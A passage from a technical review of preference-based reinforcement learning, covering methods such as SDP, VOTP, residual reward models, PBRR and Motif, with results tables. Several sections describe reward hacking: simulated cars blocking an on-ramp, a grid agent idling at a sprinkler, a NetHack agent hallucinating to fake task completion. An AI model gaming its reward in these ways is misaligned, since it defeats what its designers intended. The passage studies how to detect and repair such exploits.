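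Muslimani and Taylor label only behaviour that is almost certainly bad, so they don't have to rely on the reward model's confidence. Their method, SDP, starts with 50,000 steps of random movement and gives every step the lowest reward the environment allows, which is zero in their tasks. It trains the reward model to predict these zeros and puts the steps in the agent's replay buffer. The agent then practises briefly before the first questions, so that people judge new behaviour rather than the random movement.

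They added SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and MRN on nine tasks. In 23 of the 36 comparisons, it significantly improved either the final score or the average over training, and it never made either significantly worse. The 23 include RUNE on unlocking a door, where success rose only from 26% to 36% and the published margins of error are 23 and 39 points, so that result at least looks doubtful. The gains with PEBBLE were often large:

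| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah (return) | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped (return) | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer (success, %) | 7,500 | 10 | 66 |
| Drawer Open (success, %) | 1,000 | 4 | 36 |

Every method received the same 50,000 random steps, so extra data alone doesn't explain SDP's lead. But PEBBLE's queries to the teacher could probably include those steps, whereas SDP's queries exclude them. Some of the lead may therefore come from not wasting labels on them.

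SDP depends on the data being low-reward. Most random movement on Cheetah earns almost no reward, and SDP failed there when a fully trained agent's experience was labelled with zero reward instead. On Quadruped, SDP still helped even though some random steps earn nearly the maximum reward. PEBBLE's relabelling also protects against wrong labels, because the zeros can be replaced using later human answers. When Muslimani and Taylor froze the zeros in the buffer, performance dropped.

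They also tested SDP with 16 people who were not the researchers. The participants compared clips of two simple balancing tasks, giving 40 or 48 labels per method, and SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on both tasks. Twelve of the 16 had a background in AI, but this is still better evidence than most of the field offers, because fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies they surveyed in the same paper had tested their methods on anyone but their own authors.

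### Spreading ten labels by matching videos

VOTP, the method of Luu and colleagues, guesses the missing labels without using the reward model. It works with a fixed dataset, so the agent doesn't explore. A video model pretrained on a large collection of how-to videos turns each clip into a vector. VOTP then compares unlabelled clips with the few labelled ones using optimal transport, which matches the two sets so that the total distance between their vectors is as small as possible.

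The result is a table of weights $\mu$, in which $\mu_{ij}$ is large if labelled clip $i$ matches unlabelled clip $j$. For an unlabelled pair $(u,v)$ and $K$ labelled pairs, each with a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the score in favour of $u$ is

$$S(u,v)=4K\sum_{(w,l)}\left(\mu_{wu}\,\mu_{lv}-\mu_{wv}\,\mu_{lu}\right)$$

if there are no ties and no clip appears twice. The score lies between −1 and 1. With one labelled pair, suppose $u$ matches the winner with a weight of 0.4 and the loser with 0.1, and $v$ does the reverse. The score is 4 × (0.16 − 0.01) = 0.6, so VOTP labels $u$ as better. It discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero.

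In the drawer example, the reward model could no longer reinforce its own mistakes, because the video model stays fixed. But the video model can still make mistakes, and every unlabelled clip gets matched to something, even if it resembles none of the labelled clips.

Luu and colleagues gave each method ten labels. The table shows how many of VOTP's pseudo-labels were right and the average scores over five runs. The scores are normalised returns for Hopper and Walker and success rates in per cent for the rest. The "no reward" column shows the scores of an agent trained on the dataset with every reward set to zero.

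| Task | Pseudo-labels correct (%) | No reward | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, data from a partly trained agent | – | 28 | 37 | 9 | 91 |
| Walker, data from a partly trained agent | 99 | 19 | 32 | 65 | 66 |
| Walker, half expert data | 94 | 101 | 103 | 103 | 108 |
| Door Open | 93 | 60 | 37 | 74 | 84 |
| Drawer Open | 97 | 61 | 36 | 58 | 71 |
| Plate Slide | 95 | 38 | 15 | 23 | 58 |
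| Sweep Into | 67 | 47 | 36 | 41 | 58 |

VOTP scored highest on every task. But the datasets contain enough good behaviour that an agent can score well without any reward, and on the four manipulation tasks, agents scored lower with a reward model trained on ten labels than with no reward. On Drawer Open, VOTP scored 35 points more than the ten-label reward model but only 10 more than the agent trained without reward. SURF scored below the no-reward agent on four of the seven tasks. Luu and colleagues suspect that SURF did poorly on Hopper because its reward model trained on its own wrong pseudo-labels, which reinforced its errors.

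A third of the pseudo-labels for Sweep Into were wrong, yet VOTP came within two points of an agent trained on correct labels for all the pairs. This is only weak evidence that VOTP tolerates label errors, because even correct labels added only 12 points to what the agent learned with no reward.

With human labels instead of scripted ones, VOTP scored about the same on most tasks, but on Walker with half expert data its score fell from 108 to 91, below the score with no reward. A real robot arm trained with VOTP and five human labels lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten when trained on the labels alone.

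### Exploration as training data for the reward model

In PEBBLE, exploring first can improve the reward model only by providing better questions, but in REED the exploratory steps also train the reward model directly. Part of any gain from exploring first in REED could therefore come from more varied training data, even if the questions were no better.

None of these papers measures how much the reward model benefits from exploration. Measuring this would require running the same exploration phase twice and leaving the unlabelled exploratory steps out of the reward model's training in one of the runs. All the comparisons between REED and PEBBLE keep the exploration phase the same, so they show only that the reward model can improve a great deal without any change in exploration.

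To test the reward model without the agent's head start, Metcalf and colleagues froze the learned rewards and used them to train new agents from scratch. REED's rewards still produced better agents than PEBBLE's, so REED's advantage doesn't depend on a policy that has already learned to move.

The evidence that variety matters is indirect. Metcalf and colleagues attribute REED's smaller gains on manipulation tasks to a lack of varied data, since the states in those tasks look much alike. They give the same reason for the smaller gains with PPO, which learns slowly and so collects less varied data. That fits the results on Walker and Cheetah, but on Quadruped with 50 labels, REED raised the PPO agent's score from 0.68 to between 0.9 and 1.2, a gain at least as large as many of those with PEBBLE.

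The SDP experiments varied the unlabelled data. SDP did worst with 5,000 random steps and about equally well with 15,000 and 50,000. Data from a partly trained agent on a related task worked as well as random movement on the target task. Made-up states and actions drawn from a normal distribution worked significantly worse. The reward model therefore seems to need real experience, but not necessarily the kind that a novelty reward produces.

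SDP and RIME train their reward models towards opposite targets. RIME pre-trains on the novelty reward, whereas on Cheetah and the manipulation tasks SDP gives both random and exploratory steps the lowest possible reward. Both methods beat PEBBLE, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on real experience, whatever the target. However, SDP fails with data from a fully trained agent, which shows that the target still matters when the experience is good.

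## 2025–2026: Correcting a hand-written reward with preferences

SDP started the reward model from one assumption, that random movement earns nothing. A designer usually knows much more. Someone who wants a robot arm to open a drawer can write a reward for moving the hand towards the handle and the drawer towards its open position, and this reward will rank most pairs of clips as a person would. If it ranks 900 out of 1,000 pairs correctly, a reward model that starts from it has to change only 100 rankings instead of learning all 1,000 from labels, but nobody knows in advance which 100 are wrong.

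An agent may find the errors in a hand-written reward before the designer does. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that the designer doesn't want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for the average speed of all traffic near a motorway junction. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge, and the traffic already on the motorway goes faster. The reward may rank ordinary driving quite well, but training pushes the agent towards behaviour that is scored too highly, so even a few errors can ruin the result.

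Whether an imperfect signal saves labels also depends on the kind of errors it makes. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) found conditions for language models that together guarantee a saving in expert labels when proxy labels are plentiful. Their example is a student doctor whose advice is plentiful and an expert whose advice is scarce. One condition is that both doctors sort patients into the same groups, even if the student prescribes the wrong treatment for some groups. A learner can then get the groups from the student and needs the expert only to match groups to treatments. If the student groups together patients whom the expert would treat differently, no single treatment for that group will match the expert's advice for all of them.

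### Weighting, fine-tuning or adding

One way to use a designer's reward is to treat it as a separate goal from people's preferences. *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent on a baseline reward, asked people to compare pairs of its runs, and then looked for policies that balance the baseline against the preferences. These policies are Pareto optimal, so no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. This approach suits two legitimate goals, such as reaching a destination quickly and keeping a comfortable distance from pedestrians, but it suits a faulty baseline less well because giving the baseline less weight weakens it everywhere, including where it is right. Cao and colleagues also object that somebody has to tune the weights by hand.

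*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses preferences only to fit the weights of a small set of measurable reward terms that the designer chooses. Five terms would need only five weights, which should take few labels to fit. But adjusting the weights can't add a term that the designer forgot.

Another option is to train a reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tune it on preferences. Cao and colleagues tried this on the button-pressing task, and success levelled off at 20%. When they froze the same reward and added a learned correction, success reached 100%. The fine-tuned network's gradients had fallen almost to zero when training switched from demonstrations to preferences, which they attribute to the abrupt change of loss function. This diagnosis comes from one task. SDP and RIME both benefit from starting with reward models trained on other targets, so fine-tuning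 doesn't always fail.

One way to correct a designer's reward is to leave it unchanged and add the output of a second network trained on the preference labels. Knox and Stone also added a human signal to an environment's reward in 2010, but they gradually phased it out. Here the correction remains throughout and overrides the original reward where people disagree with it.

### A fixed prior and a bounded correction

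Residual Reward Models (RRM), the method of Cao and colleagues, compute the reward as

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\left(s,a,r^0(s,a)\right),\qquad -1\le r'\le 1$$

where $r^0$ is the designer's reward, called the prior, and $r'$ is the correction, or residual. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum, but training changes only $r'$. The correction network also receives the prior's score as an input. The rest of the method is PEBBLE without its exploration phase, because the prior is supposed to make the first clips worth judging.

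The sum has a statistical justification. If the true reward is normally distributed around the prior, the most probable reward given the labels is the one that minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(r^0+r')+\lVert r'\rVert^2$$

so the correction should be no larger than the labels require. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with the limits of −1 and 1. The two aren't equivalent, since the penalty discourages every correction a little, while the limits leave moderate corrections free and rule out large ones. If the prior gives a bad step 5 and a good step 1, the correction can close the gap by at most 2, and the bad step still wins. RRM therefore scales down priors whose scores vary too widely.

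The experiments used three kinds of prior:

- A person writes a rough heuristic. For the robot arm, it is the distance from hand to object plus the distance from object to goal, with a minus sign. For the walking robots, it is a penalty for not keeping the torso upright, which contains nothing about moving forwards.
- GPT-5, a language model, writes a reward function from a description of the task and the environment's code. The researchers took five attempts, kept the one that executed best, and never revised it.
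- Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, 50 of them when the agent receives exact positions and speeds.

GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker gives up to 1 point for walking at the target speed, 0.5 for an upright torso and 0.5 for the right height, so a walker that stands still collects half the maximum. Standing still earns much less under the benchmark's own reward, which multiplies posture by a term for speed. The correction learned from the labels therefore has to cancel part of GPT-5's reward before the robot can learn to walk. On the locomotion tasks, learning was indeed slower with this prior than with the simple torso penalty. *CoRe* (2026) uses AI models for the preference feedback as well as the reward, so their errors can enter through both.

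### What the labels added

Cao and colleagues compared RRM with PEBBLE on eight tasks, with ten runs each. Four were manipulation tasks from Meta-World, two were locomotion tasks, and two repeated manipulation tasks using camera images. On the manipulation tasks, a scripted teacher answered 50 queries every 5,000 steps, up to 10,000 for sweeping the puck and 5,000 for the others. The locomotion tasks used 500 labels for Walker and 1,000 for Quadruped.

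RRM learned faster than PEBBLE with all three priors. On manipulation tasks with exact positions as input, GPT-5's reward worked best, and the reward from demonstrations worked slightly less well. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on the true reward, so the results with that prior are little evidence of how it would work on tasks where no such reward exists.

On two manipulation tasks, agents trained only on a prior succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents that also learned a correction reached 100%. The gap was wider with images, where the hand-written and GPT-5 priors couldn't use the object's current position. Agents trained on those priors alone almost never succeeded, but those that also learned a correction solved both tasks.

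Most of these comparisons use the same label schedule for both methods. The best evidence that RRM needs fewer labels is a separate Meta-World test with five queries per round instead of 50, for a total of 500 labels over 500,000 steps. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while RRM's stayed at 85% or above with a prior reward written either by hand or by GPT-5. RRM did less well with the reward from demonstrations, because that reward gave poor guidance in states that the demonstrations never reached. At three to five seconds per answer, 500 labels take 25 to 42 minutes.

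A good prior also limited the damage from wrong labels. When the teacher reversed 10% of its answers on the button task, MRN alone succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 99% with the heuristic prior. With 15% reversed, the success rates were 2% and 46%. MRN's 16% is surprisingly low, since plain PEBBLE still reached 93% at the same 10% error rate in the RIME experiments, with 10,000 or 20,000 labels, so the size of the benefit probably depends a good deal on the set-up.

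Five volunteers also labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window. With 400 of their labels and a prior that rewarded only moving the hand to the object, RRM learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. The screen showed each clip's total reward, which ordinary users would not have, as a reference for doubtful cases. In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy.

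Cao and colleagues trained the policies for the real-arm trials in simulation with scripted labels, then transferred them to the arm without further training. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Simulation steps | PEBBLE | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 50,000 | 33.3 | 45.0 |
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Push a cube | 600,000 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Push a cube | 800,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
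| Pick up a cube and move it | 600,000 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Pick up a cube and move it | 800,000 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The prior made the largest difference on the hardest task. At 50 labels every 5,000 steps, 600,000 steps require 6,000 labels, so the trials show that the policies transfer to a real robot, but not that a person could have trained them with little labeling effort. The stated 100 trials per entry are also hard to reconcile with results such as 33.3%, which would fit 60 trials.

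### A prior that points the wrong way

Cao and colleagues also reversed the heuristic, so that the arm earned more for staying away from the button. An ordinary agent trained on this reward learned nothing useful, but RRM still reached 100% success. The correction network receives the reversed score as an input, and this score contains the same information as the original, so the network only has to learn that lower is better.

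Suppose the reversed prior gives 0.1 for a hand near the button and 0.6 for one far away. A correction of $-\tanh(3r^0)$ is −0.29 near the button and −0.95 far from it. The totals are −0.19 and −0.35, so the agent now prefers to be near the button. In the experiment, the reward model agreed with nearly all the true preferences after 50,000 steps, which took about 500 labels.

A misleading prior can still slow learning. On unlocking a door, RRM with a reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE, which had no prior. RRM with a prior of zero everywhere, which amounts to PEBBLE without its initial exploration, also started more slowly than PEBBLE. That slower start is a little more evidence that exploring first helps when the designer has no useful prior.

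### Lowering what the proxy overrates

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for proxies that agents exploit. Like RRM, it adds a learned correction $g$ to the proxy, but it differs in which runs people compare and in how it learns from the answers. It also needs a reference policy, which might come from a few demonstrations or from rules already in use. The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Each round has four steps:

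1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Record some runs of this policy and some of the reference policy.
3. Ask people to compare each run of one policy with each run of the other.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far.

If the policy has found an exploit, the comparison with the reference policy is likely to expose it. But one answer doesn't determine the correction, because either lowering the exploit's score or raising the reference's would fit it. PBRR's loss function favours lowering:

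$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\left[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\right]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-}g(\tau_w)^2$$

Here $\tau_w$ is the run that people preferred, $\tau_l$ is the other run, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. $\mathcal D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and the second term discourages any change to their scores. $\mathcal D^-$ contains the pairs that it ranked wrongly, and the third term discourages changes only to the preferred run's score, so lowering the other run's score carries no penalty. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

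Suppose the proxy gives an exploit a score of 10 and the reference a score of 4, but people prefer the reference. A third behaviour, which nobody has judged yet, scores 7. The table compares no correction with three corrections that put the reference 2 points ahead, taking $\lambda_2=0.1$.

| Correction | Exploit | Reference | Preference loss | Penalty | Total | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
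| None | 10 | 4 | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 | Repeats the exploit |
| Lower the exploit | 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | Tries the unjudged behaviour |
| Change both equally | 6 | 8 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 1.73 | Copies the reference |
| Raise the reference | 10 | 12 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 6.53 | Copies the reference |

The preference loss doesn't distinguish between the last three rows, because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Lowering the exploit's reward incurs by far the smallest penalty. The choice affects what the agent explores. Raising the reference's reward teaches the agent to imitate a mediocre policy, while lowering the exploit's reward sends it to the behavior with the next-highest proxy reward.

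This works best if the proxy's errors are mostly undeserved rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking fit this description, such as a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes. The approach can also get stuck, and they give a failure case of this kind. Suppose people prefer a behaviour with a proxy reward of 7 to the reference, but would like another behaviour, with a proxy reward of 5, even more. The next label agrees with the proxy, so the loss discourages any change to the reward, and the agent never tries the better behaviour.

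### Four tasks that invite reward hacking

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four tasks from an existing reward-hacking benchmark, with noisy scripted labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Result of maximising it | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | 6,241 |
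| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Lower costs and worse health | 1,521 |
| Traffic Control | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

The researchers compared PBRR with RRM and with a version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method that learns a reward from scratch. Three other baselines kept the agent's behaviour close to the reference policy. One trained on the uncorrected proxy, one learned a reward from scratch, and one learned a correction to the proxy. The researchers used the true reward to choose how strongly to apply this constraint, which gave those three baselines an advantage that PBRR lacked.

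PBRR finished at least as well as every baseline on all four tasks, and did better than the reference policy on each. After two rounds it was well ahead on three tasks, but in Traffic Control it only matched learning from scratch. The main results average three runs. A later check used nine runs, but with fewer rounds on every task except the tomato task. PBRR beat each baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on the same three tasks. That is a lenient standard, but the overall result is fairly convincing because no baseline significantly beat PBRR after the first labels.

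Two rounds take 722 labels on the tomato task and 12,482 on the pandemic task. Each label compares whole episodes (or thirds of an episode for insulin), which would take a person much longer to judge than one-second clips. Many of these labels are redundant, however. A pandemic round compares each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of another, and a perfectly consistent judge could rank all 158 with about 1,000 comparisons. PBRR needs fewer labels than its rivals, but the experiments don't show that a person could supply enough of them. On the tomato task, performance also dropped when noise lowered a 90% chance of a correct label to 75%.

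Removing parts of PBRR shows that both the loss and the comparisons with the reference policy matter. With the ordinary preference loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower on all four tasks. On the tomato task, the agent learned to overvalue the few tomatoes that the reference policy waters, as expected from the worked example. Removing only one of the two penalties hurt performance on the pandemic and insulin tasks but not on the other two.

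PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, but it was more sensitive to the quality of the proxy reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the proxy with a random neural network on the tomato task, PBRR no longer came close to the best possible score. They recommend learning from scratch when the designer has no informative reward. PBRR did cope with proxies that were too harsh, though it then needed more labels on the tomato task.

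### What the proofs cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a fuller version of PBRR, assuming that the true reward of a run is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. This version compares the agent with the reference if that comparison is informative enough, and otherwise compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding those two policies is intractable with neural networks, so the version tested on the four tasks leaves out the switch, and the bound doesn't cover it.

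The bound matches an earlier one by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee up to a constant factor, and their algorithm starts without a proxy, so the bound would not show a saving in labels anyway. The proof shows that starting from a proxy does little harm in the long run. Evidence of any benefit early in training has to come from the experiments.

Another theorem shows that, in the version without the switch, a policy that stays the same from one round to the next does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The theorem assumes that people never make mistakes, judge runs by regret (the reward a run loses compared with optimal behaviour), and compare every run that either policy could produce. It also assumes that the corrected reward agrees with all their answers and that the penalties fade to zero. In the experiments, the labels were noisy, depended on total reward, and covered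 only a sample of runs. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

### Success on robots, failure on tomatoes

RRM outperformed PEBBLE on all eight of its own tasks but did poorly on the reward-hacking tasks, including the tomato grid, which is much simpler than a robot arm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because of how the agent behaves under the uncorrected proxy. A reward for moving the hand towards a button produces clips of an arm near a button, so people can say which attempt was better, whereas the tomato proxy sends the agent straight to the sprinkler.

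They observed this in a grid where three tomatoes lie on the way to the sprinkler. People prefer the runs that water more of them, so the correction raises the scores of those three squares. The next policy visits the same part of the grid and never reaches the tomatoes in the top half. Since every run ends at the sprinkler, the comparisons also give little evidence about whether going there is a mistake, and more labels of this kind don't help.

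*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some theoretical support from language models. RLHF normally penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which keeps its answers somewhat random. The paper proves that, with this penalty, a policy that scores well on the true reward must also produce the best policy's answers reasonably often. An imperfect reward is therefore only sure to lead to useful comparisons if it is a good one. The result depends on the penalty, so it doesn't apply directly to the robot or tomato tasks.

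The ablations partly support the explanation. Giving RRM the PBRR loss brought it up to PBRR's level only in Traffic Control, so the loss can't be the whole difference. The baseline that learned a correction while staying close to the reference is even more informative, because it already compared the agent's runs with the reference's. With PBRR's loss, it differed from PBRR mainly in restricting where the agent could go, and it also fell short outside Traffic Control. This suggests that the agent needs freedom to try other behavior the proxy rewards, as well as labels that expose the proxy's mistakes.

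Other results fit this explanation less well. Adding comparisons between two runs of the agent's own policy slowed PBRR's early progress on the tomato and pandemic tasks, as the explanation predicts, but led to a better final result on the pandemic task. The reversed prior of Cao and colleagues also drove the arm away from the button, but RRM still solved the task. A prior can evidently point in the wrong direction without trapping the agent, perhaps because an arm moving at random still produces clips that differ in how close it gets to the button.

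The two sets of experiments also differ in ways that have nothing to do with exploration:

| | RRM on robots | RRM on the reward-hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | SAC, which reuses old experience | PPO, which does not |
| What people compare | 50-step clips | Whole episodes, or thirds of one |
| Limits on the correction | −1 to 1 per step | −1 to 1 per step |
| Rescaling of the proxy | Yes, if its scores vary widely | None described |

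The last two rows suggest another possible cause. If a proxy overrates an exploit by more than 2 points per step, a correction with these limits can't reverse the ranking, however good the labels are. PBRR's correction has no such limits. It is also unclear how much of RRM's training data came from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say in one place that RRM chooses among runs of the current policy, and in another that it matches the method that learns from scratch, which could also choose runs of the reference policy. Adding reference runs to RRM, and separately removing its limits, would show which of these matters.

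General exploration doesn't seem to replace a reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added PEBBLE's exploration phase, and then RUNE's bonus as well, to the method that learns from scratch. PBRR still did better early on, except in Traffic Control, where the version with RUNE's bonus matched it after one round. On the insulin task, most unfamiliar treatments harm the patient, so trying many different ones reveals little about which treatment is good. Nobody has combined these forms of exploration with RRM on the same tasks, which would be the more direct test.

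Labels can also target the uncertain parts of a reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people teaching a robot convey some features of a task better than others. Their method identifies which features remain unclear, asks for comparisons that would clarify them, and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, the targeted questions did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning when queries were few. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

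## 2023–2026: Intrinsic rewards and language models

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about what people want and how to get it, so they may be able to answer some questions in place of a human labeller. In games and robotics, researchers have used language models to label another agent's behaviour. When the agent being trained is itself a language model, they have tried rewarding it for exploring unusual answers or for giving answers that agree with one another.

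### Motif

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, turned a language model's choices into a reward for playing NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages in three steps:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads two messages from recorded games and picks the one that suggests better progress, or neither. It does this for 500,000 pairs.
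2. A reward model learns a score for each message from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. A new agent plays the game with these scores as its reward, either alone or added to a reward from the game.

At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need roughly 420 to 690 hours to label that many pairs.

The agent receives

$$r_{\text{int}}(m)=\frac{\hat r(m)}{N(m)^3}\quad\text{if }\hat r(m)\ge\epsilon,\text{ and 0 otherwise}$$

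where $\hat r(m)$ is the learned score of message $m$ and $N(m)$ is how often the message has appeared in the current game. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, which removes the less reliable half of the rewards. A message with a score of 2 earns 2 the first time, 0.25 the second and 0.07 the third. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, pursuing items that it had no way of using.

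Klissarov and colleagues call this an intrinsic reward because the game doesn't supply it. Unlike a novelty bonus, it encodes judgements about how to play well. By default, they prompted Llama 2 to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Without these hints, the agent still played well but scored lower.

### Results with and without the game's reward

An agent trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. On two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the game's reward never succeeded, even with a standard novelty bonus. Agents trained on Motif's reward made substantial progress on both tasks, with or without the game's reward.

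The agent trained on Motif's reward alone still benefited indirectly from the score. The recorded games came from agents trained for up to a billion steps to maximise it, so the events Llama 2 compared came from fairly competent play.

Combining the two rewards also produced an unexpected failure. In one task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time but hardly ever left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse and hallucinate, so that a nearby monster sometimes looked like the Oracle and the task counted as complete. An agent trained only on the game's reward never found this trick. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive long enough to exploit a flaw in the game's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this problem "misalignment by composition".

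A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down and look for the real Oracle. With the original prompt, the agent still sometimes succeeded at a version of the task that ruled out hallucinations, but less often.

In other ways, Motif's reward matched people's intentions better than the score did. Players start with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99% of games, while the agent trained on Motif's reward alone did so in 33%, though that figure varied widely between runs.

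### Motif's successors

Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed the need for recorded games. Their system, ONI, sends the game's messages to a language model while the agent plays, and updates the reward model as the labels arrive. A version that labels single messages as helpful or unhelpful matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle. Comparing pairs of messages, as Motif does, gave no significant improvement over single-message labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that comparisons might matter more later in the game, where the messages are more varied.

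Using one graphics processor, ONI labelled about 810,000 messages over two billion steps of play. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the version with a trained reward model performed about as well as before, so most of the language model's labels may have been redundant. A person could provide the remaining 8,000 or so labels in 7 to 11 hours.

In *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), the language model's labels train reusable skills. A person describes five skills, such as going downstairs or trading with shopkeepers, and the language model compares events separately for each. Another language model writes code that determines when each skill starts and stops. For a new task, it writes code that combines the existing skills, so the agent needs no further training or preference labels. The agent reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 46% of games,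 compared with 9% for a Motif agent trained for that task. As with the skills learned from human preferences, the agent can't perform a task that no combination of its skills covers.

These results depend on the language model's ability to recognize good play. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested Motif in an environment that gave the agent no task. Motif's reward model predicted the language model's choices on new pairs only 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. In 79% of its responses, the language model referred to a task-specific "goal" or "mission" that nobody had given it.

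### Asking a person only when the model is unsure

Robot tasks rarely include written messages, so the labeller has to interpret images. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling between a small, fast model and a more reliable labeller, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. The small model turns an image and a task description such as "open the door" into vectors, and their similarity serves as a rough reward. It then labels whichever of two clips has the higher total reward as preferred.

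ROVED builds on PEBBLE and applies RIME's filter to the small model's answers. It keeps the plausible answers and reverses those to which the reward model gives a probability near zero. ROVED can send pairs whose answers RIME would ignore to the reliable labeller, up to 32 in each batch of 128.

The reliable labeller's answers also train two small layers added to the fast model, so it makes fewer mistakes later. Without these layers, success first rose and then fell.

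On most of eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many questions to the reliable labeller. It needed 67% fewer on sweeping a puck into a hole and 80% fewer on opening a drawer. When the small model had already learned a related task, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 2,500 answers instead of 25,000. A person would need about 2–3.5 hours to give those answers instead of 21–35 hours, though the first task needed labels too. Ghosh and colleagues describe no human labellers, so the tests show how many questions a person might be spared, but not how well the method works when a person makes mistakes.

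In another experiment, the reliable labeller was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, and ROVED halved the number of questions it had to answer. Gemini took about five seconds per question, roughly as long as a human contractor, while the small model took less than a hundredth of a second.

Queries can also be longer when a model answers them, because fatigue isn't a concern as it is with human labelers. Katkuri and colleagues had a vision-language model rank three to five images at once and trained the reward model on the whole ranking. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. If three images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first is chosen as the best with a probability of 0.67 and the second is then chosen over the third with a probability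 of 0.73, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.49. The best version reached a mean final success rate of 86% with no human labels. On each of the three manipulation tasks, at least one ranking length matched or beat the other methods.

Vision-language labellers, like people, have trouble telling near-identical clips apart. *SPEAR* (2026) reports that they often give no answer when asked to compare such clips, which wastes the query. It therefore predicts which pairs the labeller can tell apart, then selects the ones likely to be informative.

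### Curiosity in a language model

When the agent is a language model, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. RLHF tends to make a model's answers more alike. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to restore variety with an intrinsic reward:

$$r_t=r^{\text{pref}}_t+\eta\,b_t$$

Here $r^{\text{pref}}_t$ is the usual RLHF reward, which combines the reward model's score at the end of the answer with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The bonus $b_t$ is based on the error of a small network that predicts how the language model's internal representation of the text will change when a token is added. A token gets no bonus if it was the model's most likely choice, which leaves about 20% of tokens eligible. Giving every token the bonus made summaries no more varied and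 lowered the preference score from 0.95 to 0.88.

In the table, variety is the share of distinct word sequences among ten answers to the same prompt, and the preference score comes from the reward model used in training.

| Task and model | Variety before RLHF | Variety, RLHF | Variety, with curiosity | Score, RLHF | Score, with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
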